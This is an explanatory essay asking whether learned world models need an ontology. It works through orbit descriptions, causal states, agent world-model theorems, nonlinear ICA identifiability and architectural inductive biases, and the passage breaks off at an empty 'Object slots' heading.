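# Do learned world models need an ontology, and can simplicity or sparsity find the right one?

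## What a world model and an ontology are

A world model is the part of a system that represents its environment well enough to predict what the system will observe. For example, a robot may use one to predict where a ball will land. The model's ontology consists of the variables it uses to represent the world, the values those variables can take, and the relations between them. Engineers seldom specify a machine-learning system's ontology. They choose the type of network, the task and the training data, and the system develops its variables during training, usually in a form that people can't read directly.

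People disagree about how much of that ontology comes from the data and how much from the engineers. "Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?", a November 2025 LessWrong post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argued that nobody will get a readable network by guessing the right ontology and building it in. A commenter doubted this framing because training data sampled from the world already carries a good deal of contact with it. The commenter suggested that perhaps current machine learning makes designers specify an ontology, or imply one through their choice of architecture and loss function, and nobody knows how to avoid this. In the commenter's view, the goal would presumably still be something like sparsity (most of a network's activity or connections being zero) or parsimony (no more variables and relations than the task needs), and so the simplest ontology that does the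 job, though that might be much harder to achieve than to describe. The commenter also raised the possibility that people should work out the right ontology themselves and then supply it.

### Three descriptions of one orbit

The crudest description of a single planet orbiting a fixed sun is a list of its past positions, such as one pair of coordinates (x, y) for each day. The orbit closes on itself, so once the list covers a full revolution, an observer can find the planet's present position in it and read off what comes next. The variables are dated positions, and the only relation between them is their order in time.

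Kepler, in the 17th century, put a shape in place of the list. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and its distance r from the sun is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

where θ is the planet's angle from its point of closest approach, a is half the length of the ellipse's long axis, and e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and nears 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. A third number gives the direction in which the long axis points, and a fourth marks where on the curve the planet is now. Kepler's other laws fix how fast it moves along the curve.

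Newton's description has no shape in it. It consists of the planet's position, its velocity and the force on it at the present moment, which obey

d²**r**/dt² = −GM **r** / |**r**|³

Here **r** is the arrow from the sun to the planet, the left side is the planet's acceleration, and GM is the gravitational constant times the sun's mass. To predict the planet's path, we move it a short way along its velocity, update the velocity using the force, and repeat. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that for a short time step Δt, the two latest positions are enough to predict the next one. The difference between them gives the velocity, so the next position is approximately 2**r**(t) − **r**(t−Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³.

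All three descriptions predict the same orbit. Kepler's and Newton's each need four numbers, and anyone who knows GM and the direction of the orbit can convert one set into the other. Three of Kepler's numbers never change, while all four of Newton's change constantly under a rule that is the same for every planet. The descriptions differ in their predictions only when something new happens, such as a passing star pulling on the planet. The list then becomes useless and the ellipse starts to drift in a way that Kepler's laws do not cover, but a user of Newton's description can add the star's force and keep predicting. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the step from Kepler to Newton to illustrate the difference between predicting a sequence well and having the mechanism behind it. A learner that has seen only undisturbed orbits has no evidence for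 choosing between the descriptions.

### Older senses of "ontology"

In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what exists. Quine's *On What There Is* (1948) proposed a test for a theory's ontology, by which the theory is committed to exactly those things that its variables must be able to refer to for its statements to be true. For example, a theory that includes "there is an x such that x is an electron" is committed to electrons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ontological Commitment*). Quine distinguished what a theory is committed to from what actually exists, which inspecting the theory's sentences cannot settle.

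Quine also distinguished a theory's ontology from its "ideology", the concepts it can express. A learned model's ontology includes some of both. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions both contain one sun and one planet, but Kepler's describes the planet by eccentricity and Newton's by force. In Quine's terms, most of that difference is ideology, as is much of what machine-learning researchers argue about under the name of ontology.

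Knowledge engineers, who build AI systems from facts and rules written by people, use "ontology" to mean a document. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993), the usual citation, treats an ontology as a written specification of a vocabulary, with definitions, that lets AI systems share and reuse knowledge. An ontology of the solar system might list the classes "star" and "planet", the relation "orbits" and the attribute "mass". People write the ontology before the system does any reasoning, and anyone can read it, but a trained network contains no such document.

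Alignment researchers have offered two toy definitions that fit a learner better. In one, each of the learner's hypotheses about the world is a program that outputs predictions. The idealised case is a Solomonoff inductor, which considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A hypothesis's ontology consists of the variables and functions defined inside its program. A Newtonian program would have variables for position and velocity and a function that returns a force, while a Keplerian program would output the same coordinates but store the orbit's semi-major axis a and eccentricity e.

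The other toy definition starts from a Bayesian learner with a generative model, an account of how unobserved quantities, called latent variables, give rise to the data. The learner has to infer or assume these variables to explain what it observes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives position, velocity, colour and lighting as examples and compares observation to rendering a 3D scene as an image. The learner gets the image and has to infer the scene. On this definition, the ontology consists of the latent variables and their relations to the data and to one another. For someone who sees a planet only as a moving dot in the sky, the planet's velocity and the sun's mass are both latent.

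"Ontology" is mainly meant to describe how a system divides its picture of the world into parts. The toy examples make this division look easier to find than it is, because a program has named variables and a generative model has separate nodes, while a neural network has no such parts marked.

### Training and inductive bias

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, including how many layers it has, which parts feed into which, what form the input takes, and how much of a sequence's past it can use. The loss function is a formula that scores the output. For orbits, it might be the squared distance between the predicted next position and the true one. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, computing the loss, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction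 that lowers it. Activations are the numbers produced at the intermediate steps for a given input. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations vary with the input, so if a network computes the force on a planet, the force will appear in the activations.

In this procedure, the designer doesn't name any variables between input and output, but does choose to represent the input as a string of coordinates, measure error by squared distance, and give the network access to either the last hundred positions or the last two. These choices matter because the data alone rarely determine what a learner should conclude. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, an essay on the mathematics of world models, gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, but the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also fits the four numbers exactly and gives 34 as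 the next one.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Every learner needs one. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds, loosely, that if any function could have generated the data, no learning method beats any other on average. A method that does well on some functions must therefore do worse on others, and its bias can be seen in the functions toward which it extrapolates from little data. Architecture and loss function both contribute to this bias. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, for instance, the length of the history available to a network determined whether Kepler's or Newton's quantities were easier to read from its activations.

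### Definitions of a world model

The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what a world model is. The term has a fairly exact meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and reward. There, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This is also the core meaning in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). Makers of video generators also use the term for systems that produce realistic footage but often don't represent actions. *World Models* prefers to call these "generative world simulators". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) limits the term to a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources.

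For a question about ontologies the disagreement that matters is whether good prediction is enough. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it is not. A program could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they find it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Their own definition concerns what goes on inside. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the observation it produces, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the observation into activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, applied to the activations, yields a simplified description φ(w) of the world:

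g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the actual living room and φ(w) is the robot's place on a floor plan. Both g and φ must come from restricted classes of simple functions. Otherwise almost any network would count as having a world model, since a complex enough g could compute φ(w) itself.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, use a stricter definition. They assume that latent variables z generate the observations x, and they count a representation Φ as having learned the world model if Φ(x) = T(z), where T is some simple transformation such as a reordering or a linear map. This presupposes a true z for the network to recover, and whether a network passes can depend on which z we choose. In the orbit example, someone who takes z to be position and velocity, and allows only linear T, must say that a network holding the four Keplerian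 numbers has failed, although those numbers contain the same information and predict the same path.

Li and colleagues' definition would probably exclude the list of past positions. Under the broader definition, a world model is any system that represents its environment well enough to make predictions, so the list is a world model with a poor ontology. The broader definition suits the commenter's question better, because if only systems with tidy internal variables count as world models, every world model has an adequate ontology by definition.

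### Linear probes

Researchers most often use a linear probe to find out what a network represents. They run the network on many inputs for which they know some quantity, such as the force on the planet, and record the activations h at one layer. Then they fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the known values. If the fit also works on new inputs, the quantity is linearly readable from that layer. The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the fit accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

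A probe can score highly even if the network has learned nothing. If the network's inputs are the planet's coordinates, for example, a probe can recover x perfectly because x was already in the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if the same sort of simple function could not have extracted it from the raw input. Force is more likely to meet this condition, since it is not a linear function of position. A probe can also score poorly even if the network represents the planet's position exactly. A network could do so by holding the planet's distance r and angle θ, but x = r cos θ is not a linear function of r and θ, so a linear probe on those two numbers could miss it.

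A probe can also find a quantity in the activations that the network doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues note that when activations allow several descriptions of the state, a probe cannot show which one drives the output. In their example, the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether the experimenters described the squares by disc colour or relative to the player whose turn it was. Researchers can partly address this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. But they still have to decide beforehand what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own probes for force. A probe can therefore confirm a proposed ontology but is poorly suited to discovering a new one.

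### Whether a model has an ontology, and which one

The commenter's question contains two that need separate answers. The first is whether a system that predicts well must have an ontology at all. In the weakest sense, almost anything has one. A light sensor that switches a wire from low to high voltage above a certain brightness sorts the world into two kinds of situation. An ontology in the richer sense requires distinct variables that have definite relations to each other and are used for more than one prediction, and it is far from obvious that every good predictor has those. A network might predict the next position correctly without any stage of its computation corresponding to an eccentricity, a force or anything else with a name. There might also be several equally good ways to divide the network into parts.

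The other question is which ontology a system ends up with, if any. When Kepler's four numbers and Newton's both fit the training data, the system's inductive bias determines which it learns. We need to find out whether a bias toward simple or sparse solutions leads to a good ontology, and people disagree about what makes an ontology good. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the realist view, that a world model should match a structure the world has independently of any observer, with the pragmatist view, that it should represent what the agent needs. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to represent where its prey is but has no need to represent particles.

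Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A proof that every accurate predictor must distinguish certain situations would not show whether it does so with ellipses or with forces. And a preference for the ontology with the fewest parts can only be applied to a system that has parts to count.

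## What accurate prediction forces on a model and what it leaves open

An ontology includes a partition, which groups together the situations a model treats alike, and a factorization, which divides the overall state into separate variables. For example, a model of a house with four rooms arranged in a square has a partition with four groups if it distinguishes every room. It could store the current room as a single label from 1 to 4, or as two variables, one for north or south and one for east or west. It could also keep the north-south variable and replace the east-west one with the diagonal on which the room lies, because those two facts also identify the room. All three versions tell the same situations apart and can support the same predictions.

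A world model must therefore commit to an ontology only in the sense that accurate prediction forces it to draw certain distinctions. It need not divide its state into any particular variables, or into variables at all.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a field that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues started in the late 1980s, gives an exact account of the distinctions a predictor needs. Suppose a process emits one symbol at each time step and a predictor has seen all the symbols so far. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

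P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

A predictor can treat two pasts alike without losing accuracy if every future is as likely after one as after the other. Otherwise, its predictions will be wrong for at least one of them.

One simple process emits 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and after a 1 it is always 0. A typical stretch is 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1. The process has infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, because the probabilities of future symbols depend only on the last symbol. State A contains every past that ends in 0, and state B contains every past that ends in 1.

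The process moves from A to B half the time and always returns from B to A on the next step, so it spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. A predictor that merges the two states can do no better than assign the symbol 1 a constant probability of 1/3. Its average uncertainty about each symbol is then about 0.918 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A predictor that distinguishes the states has one bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, which averages 0.667 bits. Merging the states therefore adds about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty per symbol, and more training data cannot reduce that difference.

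Splitting the states further gains nothing. A predictor that remembers the last two symbols has three states, 00, 10 and 01, and the process spends a third of its time in each. But 00 and 10 lead to identical predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, measure the size of a set of states by its statistical complexity, which is the average number of bits needed to say which state the process is in:

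C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. The three-state predictor has a complexity of 1.585 bits and the two causal states have 0.918.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the same holds for a large class of processes. The causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well must split the pasts at least as finely, except for pasts that have probability zero. A state that contained pasts from two causal states would have to predict with a mixture of two different distributions, and the mixture is more uncertain than the two distributions are on average. So no optimal predictor has lower statistical complexity than the causal states, and any with the same complexity has the same states with different labels.

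A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to the quantity of interest. It is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. The causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the future from the past. An ε-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes it as a system's unique smallest optimal predictor.

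### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to systems that predict the whole future. Suppose a process repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. Its future depends on which of the four positions in the cycle it is in, so there are four causal states. A system that predicts only the next symbol needs just two groups of positions, those before a 0 and those before a 1. But if it stores only the current group, it soon loses track of its position, because after a 0 the stored group doesn't determine whether that was the first or second 0 of the pair. A system that can reread the last two symbols at every step avoids this problem because it doesn't need to store its position.

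The theorem also concerns perfect predictors. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the probabilities are known exactly, that symbols and time steps are discrete, and that the statistics of the process do not change over time. They allow the number of causal states to be infinite, in which case no finite network could represent them all. A network with limited memory will merge states if doing so increases its loss by a small enough amount. If a 1 followed a 1 with probability 0.49 in the first example, merging A and B would increase the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol, and a trained network might never separate them.

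Some of the states a predictor distinguishes describe its uncertainty about the process. Before the first symbol, the predictor in the first example can't tell whether the process is in A or B, so it should assign the symbol 1 a probability of 1/3. This starting condition is a transient causal state, which the predictor leaves after one symbol and never revisits. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats transient states as a measure of the work a predictor must do to synchronise with the process.

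Causal states do not determine which variables to use to describe a state, as a planet's orbit shows. An orbit is continuous, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the definition of a causal state carries over. For a planet around a known sun, two pasts have the same future if they end with the planet at the same position and velocity. Kepler's four numbers and Newton's four numbers convert into each other, so they group the pasts in the same way. The list of past positions splits them more finely than prediction requires, because it also records how many times the planet has gone round. The causal states therefore give a reason to prefer either Kepler or Newton to the list, but no reason to prefer one to the other. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* goes further and calls the ε-machine a process's "effective theory" and its equations of motion. That is true only if a theory can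 be just a rule for moving from state to state, without also having to say that the state consists of a position and a velocity.

The states in the theorem are also "causal" only in what Shalizi and Crutchfield say is the weakest sense available, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. A predictor can use a causal state to work out what to expect if it keeps watching, but not what would happen if someone interfered.

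### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

An agent might manage without predicting anything, by learning which action works in each situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. People who disagree often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that this response could be the same in every state.

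Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result. Their theorem models the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable's values given its direct causes. An experimenter intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent then makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention, all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence its utility can be inferred from its choices.

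The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent gains 1 if it carries an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and gains 0 otherwise. It should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. Let r be the natural chance of rain, and suppose an experimenter forces rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain is then q + (1 − q)r. If the agent starts to carry the umbrella once q passes 2/7, setting this expression equal to 1/2 gives r = 0.3. The experimenter can therefore work out the probability from the agent's choices, without the agent reporting it. Repeating the test while holding the clouds fixed can show how the clouds affect the rain.

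The result still holds approximately if the agent is slightly suboptimal. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the optimum by at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may become impossible to detect. The result can fail in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but not its average, so that it never affects the best decision and cannot be recovered from the agent's choices.

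The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a severe demand. Richens and Everitt list this as a limitation and expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. Their theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and extends the result to agents whose decisions affect the environment, such as a factory robot that moves things around.

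For the question of ontology, the most important assumption is that the variables are given in advance. Before an experimenter can force rain or fix the clouds, somebody must have divided the weather into rain and clouds. The theorem shows that the agent's choices carry information about how those variables affect each other, but the agent may represent the weather in quite different terms.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

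*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

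Under these conditions, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle 101 sub-goals and at most 0.024 if it can handle 1,001.

The procedure gives the agent a series of choices, each with a different number k. The agent must try a transition many times, and it can aim either for more than k successes or for at most k. Its first action shows which it has chosen. If the transition has probability 0.7 and the agent has 100 attempts, a competent agent will aim for more than k successes when k is 60 and for at most k when k is 80. It will switch at a k near 70, and dividing that k by 100 gives an estimate of the probability.

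Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. Still, the recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became capable of longer goals. This makes the result more believable for imperfect agents, though the environment was tiny.

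The theorem depends largely on the agent being good at many different goals. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate outcomes. The behavior of an agent with a single fixed reward also contains little information about them. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, such an agent can follow a list of 20 choices, which holds at most 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits, while a full table of transition probabilities contains 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent numbers. An agent can also have a wrong model of very rare transitions and still succeed almost as often as the best possible agent.

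Another objection is to the word "contain", because the theorem shows that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent consults one when it acts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. "Contain" still describes the result better than "need", which Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) used in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*. The proof also requires the agent to see the full state, so it does not cover latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without this requirement.

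As in the earlier theorem, the researchers supply the states. The recovered model is a table of probabilities for moving between numbered states, and it doesn't show how a state divides into variables. Richens and colleagues give an example in which the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. The transition probabilities are almost always compatible with Y influencing X instead. An agent can therefore achieve every goal perfectly without knowing which variable causes the other, although it would need to know this to cope with interventions on them. Both theorems support the view that capable agents must distinguish the states that matter to their success, but neither shows how an agent will divide those states into variables.

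### Two independent Gaussians

A small calculation shows that observations can leave the variables completely open. Suppose each image in a data set shows a disc, and let z₁ be the disc's size and z₂ its brightness, both measured from their averages. The two are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

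u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

A large, bright disc has a high u₁, and a large, dim disc has a high u₂. The change loses no information, because z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, which equals u₁² + u₂². Geometrically, the change from z to u turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, and a round cloud of points looks the same after any turn or flip.

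Let x = f(z₁, z₂) be the image of a disc with size z₁ and brightness z₂. We can write the same image as

x = g(u₁, u₂) = f((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2)

A model that uses u₁, u₂ and g produces the same images with exactly the same probabilities as one that uses size, brightness and f. Even an infinite data set would give no evidence for one over the other. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so infinitely many pairs of variables give the same predictions.

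Size and brightness may be a better description than u₁ and u₂, but the distribution of the images can't show that they are. Any reason to choose them must come from something else, such as a preference for a simple f or experience with objects whose size and brightness vary separately. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a network that holds u₁ and u₂ passes if T can be any linear map and fails if T can only reorder the variables.

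### Linear mixtures and nonlinear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. In the standard example, two people speak in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. ICA tries to recover the voices by unmixing the recordings into statistically independent outputs. This would fail if both voices were Gaussian, because the outputs would remain independent after any rotation.

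Other distributions do not have this symmetry. Let z₁ and z₂ be fair coin flips with values +1 and −1. The rotated variable u₁ is then −√2, 0 or √2. If u₁ is 0, the flips differ and u₂ is √2 or −√2. Otherwise, the flips agree and u₂ is 0. The rotated variables are strongly dependent, so a learner that searches for independent variables will reject them and keep the original flips.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem generalizes this. Two different weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains how Comon used this fact to prove that linear ICA works if at most one source is Gaussian. The method recovers the sources but not their order or scale, so it can't determine how loud each voice originally was. The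 remedy adds two assumptions, that the mixture is linear and that the sources are independent and mostly non-Gaussian.

A camera does not add up size and brightness the way a microphone adds up voices, so a model of images needs the nonlinear case. The method fails again there. Suppose we have the heights and weights of many people. We can describe each person by their height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. These two numbers are independent, because the second is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. But we could equally use each person's weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight. These are also independent, and we can reconstruct the original height and weight from either pair. The first pair includes a variable for being heavy for one's height, while the second includes a variable for being tall for one's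 weight.

Mathematicians call this the Darmois construction. It always yields independent variables. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this holds even if the true sources were dependent. Finding independent variables is therefore no evidence that a nonlinear learner has found the true sources.

Non-Gaussian sources no longer help when the learner is nonlinear, because it can make any continuous source Gaussian. It can replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, rotate the results, and convert them back to the original distributions. The final variables are independent and have the same distributions as the true sources, but each one mixes all the true sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has infinitely many solutions without further structure. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent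 Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from this result.

### The search for disentangled representations

In the 2010s many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the right variables anyway. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each variable tracks one independent factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour. A common approach was to train a network to compress each image into a few latent variables and reconstruct the image from them, with a loss function that also rewarded properties such as independence between the variables.

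*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without inductive biases in both the model and the data. It also compared existing methods across several data sets. The methods produced the properties that their loss functions rewarded, but there was no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled models without information about the true factors. More disentangled representations also did not seem to reduce the number of examples a network needed to learn later tasks.

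The 2018 theorem still holds, but it leaves open the possibility that some network has the right bias for some kind of data. The experiments showed that the methods of the time did not reliably have such a bias, but they provide little evidence about much larger networks trained on other tasks. The result about later tasks weakens the practical case for disentanglement, because making those tasks easier to learn was one of its main attractions.

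*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) summarized the lessons for practitioners. The original paper had already urged researchers to state their inductive biases and any supervision openly, and to show what disentanglement is useful for. Theorists have since focused on proving which extra assumptions make the latent variables identifiable.

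### What time, environments and interventions add

Most of these proofs give the learner an auxiliary variable for each observation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) lists class labels, the time of the observation and the environment it came from as examples. The proofs then assume that the sources are independent given this variable. The disc example shows how the extra information can let the learner tell z from u.

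With time structure, the learner sees a video in place of separate images. Suppose the disc's size changes slowly, so that its correlation from one frame to the next is 0.9, while its brightness is drawn afresh in every frame and has a correlation of 0. At any one moment u₁ and u₂ are still independent. But the covariance between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the next is

(0.9 − 0)/2 = 0.45

so the present value of u₁ helps to predict the next value of u₂. Size and brightness do not help to predict each other at all. A learner that looks for variables with separate histories will therefore choose them. This adds the assumptions that the true variables evolve independently and that they do so in different ways. If size and brightness both had a correlation of 0.9, the covariance would be (0.9 − 0.9)/2 = 0 and the tie would return.

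Data from several environments can serve the same purpose. Suppose a second set of images comes from a factory whose discs vary more in size, so that z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. In this set, size and brightness remain independent, but u₁ and u₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The learner must know which images came from which factory. It must also assume that size and brightness determine the pixels in the same way in both factories, that the two are independent within each, and that their distributions change by different amounts. If both variances rose to 4, the second factory would not help. For nonlinear mixtures, the theorems require the environments to differ in more ways than this.

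*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* says that auxiliary variables resolve the identifiability problem. This is true when the data meet the assumptions, but many familiar variables don't meet them. For example, children's height and reading ability are both reasonable things to represent, but they rise together with age. Unless we hold age constant, a method that requires independent sources will replace height, reading ability or both with something else.

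Other researchers avoid auxiliary variables and restrict how the sources can turn into observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* notes that two decades of work produced few results of this kind. One of them, by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, assumes that the mixing function preserves angles, but it covers only two sources and recovers them only up to a rotation, the same ambiguity as in the disc example. More recent proofs assume that the connections between sources and observations, or between the sources themselves, are sparse.

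Interventions give a learner evidence that observation alone usually can't. Richens and Everitt describe a learner that knows the joint distribution of images and their labels perfectly. Without further assumptions, it still can't tell whether the labels cause the images or the images cause the labels. If someone changes one and the other changes too, the learner can tell which is the cause.

Interventions can also help to choose the variables. Suppose someone holds every disc at average size and lets the brightness vary as before. Then z₁ = 0, so u₁ = z₂/√2 and u₂ = −z₂/√2. In terms of size and brightness, the intervention has changed only one variable. In terms of u₁ and u₂, it has turned two independent variables into exact opposites. A learner that expects each intervention to affect only one variable will choose size and brightness, but without that expectation it would have no reason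 to prefer them. If the machine that made the discs had one dial for u₁ and another for u₂, the same learner would choose u₁ and u₂. A learner that relies on interventions finds the variables that somebody can change separately, and these may differ from one machine or agent to another.

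## What an architecture assumes about the world

Most networks train on plain recordings, without interventions or labels for the environment each recording came from. Many ontologies often fit such data equally well, so the choice between them depends largely on the architecture. An architecture assumes something about the world if a network with that architecture would predict badly or learn slowly in a world where the assumption was false.

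Some functions are impossible for a given architecture to express, whatever its weights. For example, a network that receives only a planet's latest position can't predict the next one, because the planet could be moving in either direction along its orbit. Other functions are possible to express but take more weights, data or training to learn. A network that receives the last hundred positions can compute anything that a network with two positions can by ignoring the other 98, but training may not lead it to ignore them. An architecture rules out an ontology for certain only if the network can't express it, because more data or a larger network can overcome difficulty in learning.

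### Tokens and measurements

Tokenization turns the input into a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list. In a language model, the tokens are words and pieces of words. Each token has its own embedding, a set of adjustable numbers that usually start at random values.

Suppose a designer sorts distances into bins one kilometre wide and makes each bin a token. Distances of 3.1 and 3.9 km become the same token, and training cannot recover the difference. Distances of 3.9 and 4.1 km become different tokens, which start out as unrelated as those for 4 km and 400 km. The network has to learn from data that 3.9 and 4.1 km are close together.

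The choice of what to measure also carries assumptions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two models of planets' positions in the sky. One fits smooth curves to the recorded longitudes and latitudes. The other has variables for an orbit's period, eccentricity and orientation, and calculates longitude and latitude from them. This second model builds in Kepler's assumptions that planets follow simple paths around the sun and that Mars's apparent motion comes from the relative motion of Mars and Earth. The curve-fitting model avoids those assumptions, but it treats longitude and latitude as the basic quantities.

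### Convolution

A convolutional layer, common in networks that process images, computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights everywhere:

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b)

Here x is the image and the sum runs over the patch. For a 64 × 64 image, a layer that connects every pixel to every output has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, weights, while a 3 × 3 filter has nine. Using fewer weights does no harm if the relationships that matter are between nearby pixels and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

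These assumptions can fail. In chess, a white pawn one step from promotion matters more than one on its starting square, though the two look alike. A convolutional network that averages its final outputs over the whole image can't represent where the pawn was, except through effects at the borders. After ten layers of 3 × 3 filters, each output depends on only a 21 × 21 pixel square, so two balls 30 pixels apart can't affect the same output. Adding layers removes that limit. Supplying each pixel's coordinates as extra input lets the network represent location, but it must then learn when location matters.

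### Graph networks

A convolutional layer has no variable for a ball, only a grid of local patterns. A graph network starts from a list of entities, each with a vector of properties hᵢ, and computes a message for every pair. Each entity then updates its own vector from the sum of its messages:

hᵢ′ = ψ(hᵢ, Σⱼ φ(hᵢ, hⱼ))

The functions φ and ψ are learned, and every pair shares them. The design assumes that the world consists of entities, that the same rule governs every pair, and that the order of the list doesn't matter. Gravity fits these assumptions well because the force on a body is the sum of the pulls from all the others. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a graph network trained on orbital data recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it, so the network didn't have to learn that bodies exist or that forces act between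 them.

Suppose the presence of a third body changes how strongly two others attract. A network that only sums terms for pairs cannot express this. But if the messages are long vectors and ψ is flexible, their sum can record the whole arrangement of neighbours, and ψ can compute the three-way effect from it, although this is hard to learn. Processing pairs also takes a lot of computation, as *World Models* notes, because their number grows with the square of the number of entities. Ten entities form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000.

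### Object slots

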